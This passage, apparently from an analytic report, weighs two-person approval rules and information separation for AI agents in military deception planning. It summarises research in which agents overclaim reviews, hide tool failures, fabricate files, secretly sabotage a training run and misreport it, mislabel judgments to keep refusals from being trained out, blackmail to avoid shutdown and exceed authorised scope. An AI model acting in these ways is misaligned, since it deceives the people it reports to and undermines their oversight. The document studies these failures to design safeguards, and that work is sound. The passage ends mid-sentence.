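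The armed forces call the rule two-person integrity when it applies to cryptographic keys. The US Air Force applies it to all Top Secret keys and to the equipment that generates them. The training text *Two-Person Integrity* explains that two authorized people must be present whenever anyone handles the material. The containers have two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations.

### Two credentials for one request

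Requiring two passwords to unlock a tool would give the corps little protection, because two officers might unlock it at 0600 and the deception agent could then transmit anything for the rest of the day. Splitting a secret key between the officers has the same weakness. Pedersen describes Adi Shamir's 1979 method, which divides a key into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild it and k − 1 reveal nothing about it. Whoever holds the rebuilt key can then use it for any request.

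The approvals should therefore apply to one exact request. For event 14 of the deception plan, it could work like this:

1. The deception agent asks to switch on the northern emitters from 0200 to 0400. The decoy server holds the call and computes a hash of its contents, including a request number and an expiry time.
2. The server chooses two cleared officers and shows each of them the operation, site and times, copied from the call.
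3. Each officer signs the hash with a key on his own smart card.
4. The server checks that both signatures cover the same hash, have not expired and belong to two different people on the approvers' list.
5. The server runs the call once and marks the request number as used.

If the agent changes the site after the first officer has signed, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches.

*Multi-party approval with JIT Access 1.2* (2023) describes a similar tool for granting temporary rights on Google's cloud. The tool issues a signed, expiring token that lists the requester, the reviewer, the role, the resource and the reason. The requester chooses the reviewer, which seems unwise for a deception. Google warns in its handbook on secure systems that social pressure can lead to bad approvals, and rank would add to that pressure in a headquarters. NIST suggests rotating approval duties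 to make collusion harder. Google also prefers approving narrow operations to approving broad roles, because the second person knows much more precisely what he is authorizing.

Software can count two signatures that both came from one person. An officer might have two accounts, or use a card that a colleague left in the reader, and an administrator might add a false name to the approvers' list. Changes to the list should therefore need two people as well. NIST's catalogue includes a two-person rule for moving or deleting audit records, which Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces.

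### How much a second checker adds

Suppose each officer misses a wrong request with probability p, and r is the correlation between their misses. Then

P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that both officers miss a request if their mistakes are independent. The second is the added chance from their tendency to miss the same requests. If r is 0, one officer's miss doesn't change the chance that the other misses too. If r is 1, they miss exactly the same requests, so the second officer catches nothing the first missed.

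The corps's agents were making two wrong requests a day, or 60 in a 30-day operation. With p at 0.1, a single officer would approve six of them. Two officers would do better, by an amount that depends on r:

| Correlation r | Chance that both miss | Wrong requests approved out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.028 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 6 |

The table assumes that each officer stays as careful in a pair as alone. If r is 0.5 and each relaxes enough to miss 17 percent of wrong requests instead of 10 percent, the pair is no better than one careful officer.

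Two reviewers also block more legitimate requests than one, because either can refuse. If each refused 14 percent of them, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the best prompt, two reviewers acting independently would together refuse 26 percent.

### Evidence from hospitals and nuclear guards

Hospitals commonly require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before giving them to a patient. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The rate with two was 29 percent lower, but the comparison's researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically. If the second nurse had checked independently and missed one error in ten, the rate would have been 90 percent lower.

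Later reviews have not settled the question. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double checking lowers error rates, though the paper's own data linked double checking to a 30 percent lower risk of missed doses. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, citing a review by Koyama and colleagues, calls double checking as nurses practice it ineffective. "Insufficient evidence" seems the fairer conclusion, because most of the comparisons did not establish whether the nurses had checked independently.

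Two officers may often sign off without each making an independent check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* distinguishes an independent check from a "primed" one, in which the second nurse confirms what the first has already found, and notes that a completed form does not show which kind took place. The barriers it lists include interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse, all of which are likely in a headquarters at night. The corps's software could at least hide the first officer's decision until the second has made his own.

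Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* makes the more general argument that adding safeguards could reduce security. Sagan wrote it after the September 11 attacks, when the United States was adding guards at nuclear facilities. He argued that extra guards could backfire in three ways: several safeguards may fail together because of a common-mode error, each guard may leave the work to the others (social shirking), and people may take more risks because they feel better protected (overcompensation).

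Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, as Sagan acknowledged, and not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that the effect is possible, but not how often it occurs at real sites.

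Unlike a larger guard force, a two-person rule prevents one dishonest officer from approving anything alone. But the number of pairs who could collude grows quickly with the number of eligible officers, from 10 among five officers to 45 among ten. The same threat can also work on both members of a pair. In the 2004 Northern Bank robbery in Belfast, which Pedersen recounts, criminals seized the families of two bank officials who held vault keys, and the officials let them in. A commander who presses two subordinates to approve a transmission creates a much milder form of the same problem.

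### An AI model as one of the two

A deception cell short of cleared officers might want a language model to give one of the two approvals. Commercial software already combines the judgments of several models. Microsoft (2026) describes an agent toolkit that uses majority voting to defend against tampered memory, alongside quorum approval. The value of a second model depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

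*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. The rate was 97 percent for two closely related Llama models. It was 99.87 percent for a Google model and a model from the company Writer, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. More accurate models had more similar errors, so buying a better checker might lower p but raise r.

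Larger groups of models also fail together. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 problems, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

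However, at least one of those 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. A majority vote overrules a lone correct answer, but if every approver must agree, one correct objection is enough to block a bad request. The disadvantage is that one mistaken objection also blocks a good request.

None of these studies gives a value of r for the corps. They used exam-style questions and mostly measured whether models chose the same wrong answer, but the formula depends on whether two checkers miss the same bad request. They are still a good reason not to assume that two models are independent.

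Two copies of one model should count as a single approver. A document that persuades the deception agent that the commander has consented will probably persuade its copy too, and both would share any tendency to mislead. Surapani and colleagues recommend asking whether any authorization depends on a model being truthful about its intent, a question they say most deployments cannot yet answer satisfactorily.

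A model and a tired officer are more likely to make different mistakes than two tired officers are. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated checker caught most of the dangerous commands that the testers let through. The Air Force's rules let an unqualified person do a specific task in a no-lone zone only when a qualified pair escorts him. By analogy, a model could examine every request and refuse the bad ones, but two officers would still have to approve the rest.

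### Which deception operations justify the delay

Adding a second officer would double the time the corps spends reviewing 200 requests a day, to almost four hours. Ten requests would take the two officers only 11 minutes in total. The corps should therefore reserve the two-person rule for operations that reach the enemy and can't be undone, such as delivering a false order or putting the northern division on the air. Drafting an order or planning a decoy site does not need a second approver, because nothing has left the cell.

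A two-person rule adds almost no delay to scheduled events, since the officers can sign for event 14 the day before. It is harder to apply to improvised radio traffic, because if two officers had to confer before the imaginary division answered a call, the pause might reveal the deception. They could instead approve a time window and a set of permitted messages in advance, but they would then know less about what the agent would transmit.

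Any one officer should be able to stop a transmission. The Air Force likewise requires members of a pair to take immediate steps to prevent or stop an unauthorized act.

Two-person rules need a provision for emergencies. NIST tells organizations to consider the risks of dual authorization where safety requires an immediate response, and the Air Force allows exceptions for immediate threats to people or weapons but not for war plan exercises. Google recommends an emergency bypass that only a few people can use and that is closely monitored and regularly tested. If the second duty officer can't be reached, the corps might let the first keep an approved radio network on the air but not start a new event.

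### The test cases and the commander's briefing

The rule could help prevent the leak if the cell's server required two people to approve removing the deception category from any file. That would stop a planner from moving the appendix to a shared folder on his own, but he could still retype it.

The two-person rule works well against unauthorized use because neither the agent nor the commander could start a transmission alone. Two members of the deception cell might still approve a transmission that no higher headquarters had approved, because both want their plan to succeed. If one approver came from the headquarters above, the two would probably be less likely to make the same mistake. The server could also reject any request without an approved event number.

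A second checker adds almost no protection against the inherited falsehood. Two intelligence officers who are not on the access roster would both accept the log entry about the northern division, because neither would know it was false.

The two-person rule won't catch the false report unless the corps applies the rule to what the agent tells the commander. The corps could apply it to the morning briefing, since there is only one a day. An engineer officer and a supply officer could each read the engineer reports and record whether the bridging equipment is on time before seeing the agent's version. Both would write "late", and software would flag the conflict with the agent's "on schedule".

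Pedersen describes ISE-T, a computer system that works in much the same way. Two administrators must each make the same change separately, and the system accepts it only if the results match. When its designers asked test users to plant back doors, no two users planted the same one, so the system detected them all. The method suits a few important facts, but if the officers had to use it for every sentence, they would be writing the briefing themselves. They could still miss an omission unless they had their own list of what the commander needs to know.

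The power to refuse is also riskier for a briefing than for a weapon. Wrongly refusing a weapons task leaves the weapon where it was, but wrongly refusing a sentence in a briefing could keep bad news from the commander. The officers should therefore be able to attach an objection to a sentence but not delete the sentence.

The commander also asks his agent questions throughout the day. If each answer had to wait for two officers, he could just ask them instead. A more practical rule would apply to the order that follows. Before the corps issued the order to cross, two officers would each confirm from the engineers' own records that the bridging equipment had arrived. They would find that it was late even if the agent had told the commander all day that it was there.

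## What the command-facing agent must know about friendly deception

The command-facing agent, like the two uncleared officers, cannot tell that the northern division is imaginary, because the controls that block its access to deception material also prevent it from learning which reports are false.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn of this danger for people: friendly forces who don't know about a deception may receive the false information and act on it. To reduce that risk, deception planners must know what the rest of the force intends to do, but the rest of the force doesn't have to know about the deception. The Joint Chiefs also want deception centrally planned and directed, partly to avoid confusion and conflicts with other operations.

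An uninformed agent could also damage the deception. If it helps choose targets, it might recommend destroying an enemy listening post in the north through which the corps's false radio traffic reaches the enemy general. This is why the Joint Chiefs say targeting planners need to know which enemy sensors to leave alone. The agent might also send the real bridging trucks south in daylight, on a road the enemy watches. The trucks would then be what the US Army calls a competing observable, a visible sign that contradicts the deception story. Planners have to counter such signs or accept the risk.

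### The dilemma

The case against keeping the agent ignorant leads to an equally awkward case against telling it:

1. The commander and his staff rely on the agent to describe their own forces.
2. Some of the records it reads contain friendly deception, such as the signals log that lists the northern division.
3. The agent either knows which records are false or does not.
4. If it does not know, it will sometimes report a false record as true.
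5. If it does know, some of the people who question it will not be cleared to hear the truth.
6. It must then withhold the truth from those people or disguise it.

Either way, somebody on the corps's own side gets an incomplete or false picture.

Suppose a supply officer who is not on the access roster asks how much fuel to send north on Thursday. An uninformed agent calculates fuel for a full division, and the officer sends tankers to an empty forest while the real crossing runs short. An informed agent could answer "none", but the officer would want to know why. It could also give the same figure, knowing it was wrong.

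The corps has several ways to ease the dilemma. It can try to keep deception out of the agent's records, although somebody would have to recognize every false item. It can tell the agent that a record is unreliable without saying why. It can give the commander and the supply officer different agents. The agent can also withhold the truth, which is not necessarily lying.

### Friendly forces misled by their own side

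The clearest historical cases are Britain's decoy airfields in the Second World War, which used lights to imitate runways at night. According to the Norfolk and Suffolk Aviation Museum, some British aircraft tried to land on them, sometimes fatally. The British then added a bar of red lights across the false runway, visible to approaching pilots. A pilot who knew what the bar meant could avoid the site without knowing anything else about the decoys.

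The Air Ministry expected such mistakes. Kent Archaeological Society's *Discovering Kent's wartime airfields that never were* quotes an order telling decoy crews what to do if a friendly pilot signals that he wants to land. Wartime Airfields' *Decoy Airfields* describes a Wellington bomber that came down on the decoy at Nazeing while returning from an operation, and a training aircraft that did the same. These are museum and local-history accounts, and none gives a total for the accidents.

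A better-documented disaster, at Brest in August 1944, had a different cause. The Ghost Army, a US Army deception unit, used dummy tanks, false radio traffic and recorded engine noise to imitate tank battalions outside the city. An infantry intelligence officer reported that the Germans installed 20 to 50 more anti-tank guns in response, according to the Ghost Army Legacy Project's *Operation BREST (20-27 Aug 1944)*. Company D of the 709th Tank Battalion then attacked from the same place and lost five tanks before it reached its starting line.

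The decoys had not fooled Company D, which had been working with the deception unit. The Ghost Army Legacy Project's *23rd Headquarters Special Troops* attributes the losses to a miscommunication or a failure to understand the deception's effect. The deception unit's operations officer later wrote that the tanks should not have attacked there. An agent that helps the corps plan attacks would therefore need both a list of decoys and information on where they had drawn the enemy's guns.

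Not knowing about a friendly deception does not always cause harm. In the 1991 Gulf War, nearly 17,000 US Marines waited at sea off Kuwait, expecting to land, and learned that they would not only when the ground war began. According to a naval history reproduced by the Joint Chiefs, the threat of a landing tied down at least seven Iraqi divisions. The Marines could do their job without knowing the plan because they only had to prepare and wait. But the agent's figures go into other people's plans, so a mistake in them can spread.

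### An uninformed agent with a human editor

The corps could withhold the deception from its agent and have a cleared officer correct what the agent writes, much as the deception officer already has to correct the staff's reports. The agent would then have no secret to reveal, and the officer could delete the northern division from the morning briefing.

Deleting the imaginary division's name from a briefing does not correct everything the agent derived from it. If the briefing reports five divisions available when there are only four, the officer has to know that the total includes the imaginary one. The same error may affect the fuel estimate, the road schedule and the advice on how large a reserve to keep. The officer would need a record of what the agent had read and would sometimes have to redo the agent's calculations.

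The agent also must not see the corrections. If it saves the edited briefing and compares it with its own draft, it can tell that somebody removed the northern division. Uncleared staff could make the same comparison if they saw the draft.

An editor can correct one briefing a day, but not the agent's answers to every question from forty officers. The commander knows about the deception, so he can correct some answers himself, though he too could miss a false division counted in a total. Nobody corrects the answers the supply officer receives.

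The false records may also outlast the operation. The Joint Chiefs advise that it is usually better not to reveal a deception afterward, even to friendly forces. Unless a cleared officer quietly removes the entries, the agent could still be counting the northern division months later.

### A separate cleared agent for the commander

Another possibility is to give the commander a second agent that is cleared for the deception and answers only him and others on the access roster. It can tell him that the northern division consists only of radio traffic. Everyone it talks to is allowed to know about the deception, so it never has to hide it.

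The command-facing agent should be separate from the deception cell's own agent. It needs to read the deception plan and follow the enemy's reaction, but it does not need a transmitter or a tool for drafting false orders. The corps would widen the agent's access to information while strictly limiting its actions.

A commander who wants to use what he has learned about a deception can't forward the agent's text to his staff, because it carries a deception label. He has to judge for himself what is safe to retype. Even an order that never mentions the deception, such as "Send no fuel north," can reveal it by prompting people to ask questions.

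A cleared agent solves the commander's problem but not his staff's. The staff's agent would still count five divisions, and the supply officer would still send tankers to the forest. The cleared agent also puts a copy of the plan on one more system that the corps has to protect.

### A lookup service that gives no reasons

The staff's agent needs a warning that it can safely receive, and the deception cell could provide one through a lookup service. Before the agent uses a record, its software sends the record's number to the service, which returns either nothing or the mark "do not rely on this", without giving the reason. If the northern division's record is marked, the agent can leave that division out of its total. This works much like the bar of red lights on a decoy runway, which warns friendly pilots not to land there.

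The mark would attract attention if the service used it only for deception, so the service also marks records for ordinary reasons, such as a faulty sensor or an outdated position. Suppose 20 of the corps's 1,000 records are planted. The service marks those 20 and 80 others that are unreliable for ordinary reasons.

Before the lookup, the chance that a given record is planted is

20 ÷ 1,000 = 2 percent.

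Once a reader sees a mark on it, the chance is

20 ÷ (20 + 80) = 20 percent.

A marked record is ten times as likely to be planted as one picked at random from the full set, though four out of five marked records are still not planted. The absence of a mark reveals even more, because none of the other 900 records is planted. A spy who could use the service would know to believe those 900 and would have only 100 left to investigate.

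The service could hide the planted records better by marking some sound ones too:

| Marks on records that are not planted | Total marks | Chance that a marked record is planted | Sound records marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 20% | 0 |
| 180 | 200 | 10% | 100 |
| 380 | 400 | 5% | 300 |
| 980 | 1,000 | 2% | 900 |

The leak disappears only when every record is marked, which makes the marks useless. Each extra mark also gives the corps's own staff a false warning, which might be on the engineer report showing that the bridging equipment is running late.

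If the service marked only ten of the 20 planted records, the chance that a marked record was planted would fall to 10 ÷ 90, or 11 percent, but the agent would treat the ten unmarked planted records as true.

The 20 percent figure also assumes that a reader knows only that a record is marked. Suppose the 80 ordinary marks are spread evenly over ten sectors, while all 20 planted records concern the north. Then 20 of the northern sector's 28 marks, or 71 percent, are on planted records. A sudden rise in marks on the day the false traffic starts would be another clue.

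It would help to mark every radio intercept from an unidentified transmitter, as the staff might already do for a policy engine. If 300 such intercepts included all 20 planted records, each would have about a 7 percent chance of being planted. The warning would be accurate for all 300, and the corps could start using it long before the deception began. This would not work for a false order that looks like an official document, because nothing about its origin would justify a mark.

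The service should answer lookups only from the agent's software, and only about records the agent is about to use, because anyone who could make 1,000 lookups could copy the whole list of marks. Even with these limits, staff who compared the agent's total with the signals log could work out which division the agent had left out.

A mark also doesn't supply the true information. The agent can correct a total by leaving out an imaginary division, but if the marked record gives a false time for the crossing, the agent still needs the real time from somewhere else.

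### Refusing, withholding and lying

Once an agent has a mark or a secret, it has to respond somehow to people who are not cleared for the reason. If the supply officer asks whether the northern division will be ready on Thursday, it could respond in one of three ways:

- Refuse to answer. The agent replies that it does not answer questions about readiness.
- Disclose that it is withholding something. It replies that it cannot give a reliable answer about this division and names an officer to ask.
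- Give a false answer. It replies that the division will be ready.

A refusal protects the secret only if the agent also refuses when there is nothing to hide. If it answers for every division except the northern one, the supply officer will notice. It would have to refuse all questions about readiness, which would make it much less useful to him.

If the agent tells the officer that it is withholding something, it reveals more, but he knows to check before he sends the tankers. A false answer may hide the deception best, but it is also the most likely to make him waste the fuel.

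A true sentence can mislead the commander as well as a false one can. The agent might reply that the signals log shows a division transmitting in the north. If it doesn't know about the deception, it has innocently passed on a false impression. If it does know and chooses those words to make him believe the division is there, the corps should treat the reply as a false answer.

Need-to-know rules plainly allow people to withhold information from colleagues. Lying to them is harder to justify, since the US Army's ban on deception that misleads the US Government appears to rule out deceiving a supply officer in an American headquarters. But Army doctrine leaves some doubt, because it allows the plan for ending a deception to include a cover story in case questions arise, and does not specify who might ask them.

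A command-facing agent should not give false answers to its own side, even if the rules allow a human officer to do so. An agent permitted to mislead the supply officer but not the commander would have to tell their requests apart every time. Even if it did, the supply officer might put the false answer in his own report, which the commander would read. If planners believe a staff officer has to be told a cover story, they should take the question to their lawyers and not involve the agent.

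The agent could be allowed either to refuse to answer staff questions or to say that it is withholding something. When it withholds something from the commander, it should always say so and name the deception officer as the person to ask. This would reveal little to the commander, who already knows about the deception.

An agent that is allowed to withhold information could use that permission to mislead the commander. To hide the late bridging equipment, it could say that it could not discuss the equipment, and the commander might assume that the deception was the reason. The surrounding software, not the agent, should therefore write any notice that information is being withheld, and only when the lookup service has marked a record relevant to the question. Neither engineer report is marked, so the software would add no notice, and the commander could treat the agent's unexplained silence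 as a reason to call the engineers.

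## Whether separation keeps the command-facing agent honest

A commander might hope that keeping the deception cell's plans and tools away from his agent also keeps the agent honest. The argument would go like this:

1. To mislead a commander, an agent needs deception tools or deception material.
2. Separation removes both from the command-facing agent.
3. The separated agent therefore cannot mislead the commander, or at least will not.

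If both premises are true, they establish what the agent "cannot" do. Concluding what it "will not" do, which is a claim about its disposition, also requires the premise that agents become dishonest only through contact with deception.

The second premise is already doubtful, because a planner can misfile the deception appendix, and in 2026 several agents got out of test environments that were meant to be isolated. Even perfect separation would keep only the corps's own deception material from the agent. A commercial model has learned from its training text how people lie, and it needs some of that knowledge to recognize an enemy ruse.

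### Misleading people with ordinary tools

The first premise is false if an agent can mislead people when all it can do is read files and write a report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models from seven developers jobs of this kind, such as checking a payment service's code before release. Every set of files was small enough for the model to read in full. In their instructions, the researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review and put no pressure on them to lie.

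In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, it wrote a misleading report that either claimed a complete review (52.8 percent) or didn't mention the unopened files (27.5 percent). The share of misleading reports ranged from 59 to 96 percent across the models. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

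The commander's agent could easily do the same. Suppose it opens three of five engineer reports, misses the two that show the bridging equipment is late, and writes that it has checked all five. That claim is a false report, since the agent's tool-call record shows it opened only three. Smyth and colleagues make no claim about intent, and a careless agent would produce the same false report as a devious one.

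Other experiments come closer to showing that agents misreport things they know. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete properly, for instance because the tool for reading files was broken. They define upward deception as

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(actions, goal),

where Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the commander tells his agent to confirm the arrival time with the engineers and the message fails to send, the agent's actions score 0. If it then reports the time as confirmed, the report scores 1.

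When the reading tool was broken, the agents answered without mentioning the failure 62.5 percent of the time on average. Asked to download a document that did not exist, they secretly wrote a fake one in 45 percent of cases. In some logs, the agent noted that a search had found nothing, then gave a specific figure.

Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem reduced concealment, but not enough. In the three models that Guo and colleagues tested this way, the rate fell from 63.8 to 25 percent, from 83.3 to 50 percent, and from 77.5 to 30 percent. Fixed answer formats made agents more deceptive, and removing the format requirement cut one model's rate from 87.5 to 47.5 percent. Headquarters prefer fixed formats, so any form that agents fill in should have a box for "not known".

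### Deliberate deception in simulated jobs

Agentic misalignment is when an agent pursues its own aim against its instructions. Anthropic studied this in 2025 by putting models from several companies into simulated jobs, where some blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down and some took part in corporate espionage. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up with newer models.

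In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project to remove certain internal representations from a model. The agent had objected to the latest experiment, and the project leader had overruled it.

1. The agent reasoned that canceling the job would alert the team, who would simply restart it.
2. It found that the training program would load a file from a temporary folder without checking that the team had approved it.
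3. It put a file there that had the right format but contained only zeros, so the training ran without removing anything.
4. It reported that the job had completed successfully and left out the file.
5. The project leader then asked whether the run had used the approved settings and whether the summary had omitted any changes. Only then did the agent admit what it had done.

The agent secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, and needed only permission to write a file and post a message to do so. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never did in 200 runs, although many of them interfered openly.

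Lynch and colleagues also asked models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions. In every transcript, the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 percent of the time. The rate was 27.8 percent without that statement and 16.7 percent when the prompt reversed the consequence. In some cases, models identified the correct label in their written reasoning before giving the wrong one.

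A briefing agent usually knows what its report is for. If it has read that any delay will cancel the crossing, it might describe the bridging equipment differently. A more precise question would help, since a stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7 percent. The commander should therefore ask when the equipment will arrive instead of whether the crossing is on schedule. Letting the agent withhold an answer helps less than one might expect, since several Claude models acting as judges still gave the wrong label in 4.4 to 26.7 percent of cases when they could decline to give one.

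The main objection to this research is that the situations are contrived. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures, adjusted the scenarios to particular models and warn against ranking models by the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The judges also saw only transcripts chosen to touch on values that Claude models tend to defend. Models from other companies mislabeled these transcripts much less often. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two of the 2025 scenarios, every model refused the espionage, and the models mostly refused the blackmail or hedged. But the scenarios were public by then, and the paper calls for harder, less well-known ones.

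The file reviews are much less open to this objection, because they were ordinary jobs with no conflict and nothing to hide, but they are weaker evidence of deliberate deception. Together, the two kinds of experiment are enough to reject the first premise, though neither provides a rate the corps could apply to its own agent.

Experiments in military settings are rarer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models played national decision makers. The models deceived without being told to, and some disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. Some of the deception may have been aimed at rival nations, which differs from misleading one's own commander. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) warns that a military agent could misreport enemy positions or omit serious risks, but this is an argument, not an experimental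 result.

### Models that exceed their instructions

OpenAI found the same problem in one of its own models, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some tests, and that it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it communicated its work to the user.

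In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models stay within a stated scope by telling agents to break into simulated networks and naming several systems as off limits. Willison quotes the institute as finding 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts. According to OpenAI, two of the 19 involved one of its models and the rest involved another company's. It is unclear how far the agents realized they were dealing with real people.

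A good result in one setting may not carry over to another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, the version before the shelved one, as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. But UK AISI found that in its simulations, Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

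These tests concern actions, and limits outside the model can block many of them. The tests also suggest that a written instruction is a poor substitute for such a limit. A standing instruction that forbids the agent to mislead the commander has no outside limit to back it up.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that it would be rational for an agent to scheme against the person it works for when its aims may conflict with that person's, it has private information about what it has done, and it knows about the oversight. The commander's agent has private information whenever it has read more than the commander has. Keeping it away from a radio transmitter changes none of these conditions.

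### Whether training on deception spreads

Contact with deception could still make an agent less honest, and how long the effect lasts depends on whether the agent reads deceptive material or is trained on it. Text that an agent reads affects its current task, and later ones if the software saves the text to memory. Training changes the model's weights, so it can affect everything the model does afterward.

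The deception cell might want to fine-tune a model, training it further on a small set of examples, so that it writes more convincing false orders. Fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes produces bad behavior on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious advice on other subjects. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), it misbehaved on about 20 percent of unrelated tasks, up from zero.

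Fine-tuning on bad examples can also make a model less honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model on risky financial data lowered its score on MASK from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) also uses MASK to study how fine-tuning on bad examples affects honesty.

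Both experiments used material that was bad for the person receiving it. Lawful ruses, openly labeled as meant for the enemy, might have a weaker effect, but there seem to be no published tests of this. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but varying from question to question, so a short honesty test could easily miss it.

Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. During fine-tuning, developers add an instruction that explicitly asks for the bad behavior or explains it, then omit the instruction when the model is in use. The deception cell would probably include such an instruction anyway, by telling the model that it is writing false orders to deceive an enemy.

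*Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied three common remedies, which were inoculation, mixing in harmless examples, and fine-tuning on good examples afterward. All three could appear to work while leaving bad behavior that something in the prompt could still trigger. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the triggers can include harmless instructions and even the opposite of the training instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method and found that negating the training instruction often brought the behavior back.

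If a corps used one fine-tuned model both to write false orders and to advise the commander, an engineer might tell the commander's agent, "You are not writing false orders. Always tell the commander the truth." That resembles the instruction used to train the model to write false orders, so it might trigger the behavior the engineer wanted to prevent.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

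In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another by training on text that has no visible connection to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how the standard experiment works:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
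3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it sometimes answers "cat" much more often than before.

The corps might cause something similar by fine-tuning the commander's agent on routine supply reports that the deception agent had written. A reviewer could read every report and find nothing wrong.

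Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are two narrow matrices, r is their width (the rank) and α sets the size of the correction. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They did not find it in Llama 3.1.

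The effect of fine-tuning also depended on the wording of the prompt. In one test, a model had an 8.9 percent chance of mentioning wolves before fine-tuning. Afterward, the chance was 97.9 percent when the model's standing instructions matched those used in training and 0.9 percent when they differed.

A liking for wolves is also very different from a tendency to mislead a commander. The risk seems much smaller than that of emergent misalignment, and the corps can easily avoid it by never training the commander's agent on text from the deception cell.

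### Separate prompts, copies and models

"Separate agents" can mean three different things, and they offer different protection if the cell trains its agent on deception.

| Arrangement | Weights | Where the effects of training on false orders could appear |
|---|---|---|
| One model with two sets of instructions | Identical | In both agents |
| Two fine-tuned copies of one model | Same original weights, different corrections | In the deception agent only, unless staff load the wrong correction or train the other copy on its output |
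| Two separately trained models | Different | In the deception agent only, unless staff train the other model on its output |

If the deception agent and the commander's agent are the same model with different instructions, they have separate contexts and possibly separate permissions, but they share weights. This may be acceptable if nobody fine-tunes the model on deception, because writing a false order in one context does not change the weights. But if the deception cell fine-tunes the shared model, it also changes the commander's agent.

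Using two fine-tuned copies avoids this problem, and is the strongest case for separation. With LoRA, the corps could store the original weights once and load the deception adapter only for the cell. This needs less hardware, but the honesty of the commander's agent would then depend on a software setting. Running two complete copies on separate servers would be safer.

Using separately trained models also reduces the chance that one hidden fault affects both agents. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and all twelve models in the file-review experiment produced misleading reports. Buying the commander's agent from another supplier would not remove a fault that both suppliers' models share.

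None of these arrangements improves the model the commander started with. Even if training on deception makes models less honest, a model without such training may still be dishonest. The file-review experiment used ordinary commercial and open-weight models that had not been fine-tuned on deception for the test.

No published experiment appears to have compared a command-facing agent with and without separation from a deception agent. Researchers could do so by making three versions of the commander's agent from one model. The first would be the original model, the second would share weights with a model fine-tuned on false orders, and the third would be trained on that fine-tuned model's routine reports. Each version would read the two engineer reports and brief the commander, and researchers would count how often it described the crossing as on schedule.

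The test would need many runs. To detect a rise in false reports from 10 to 15 percent, with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference, each version would need about

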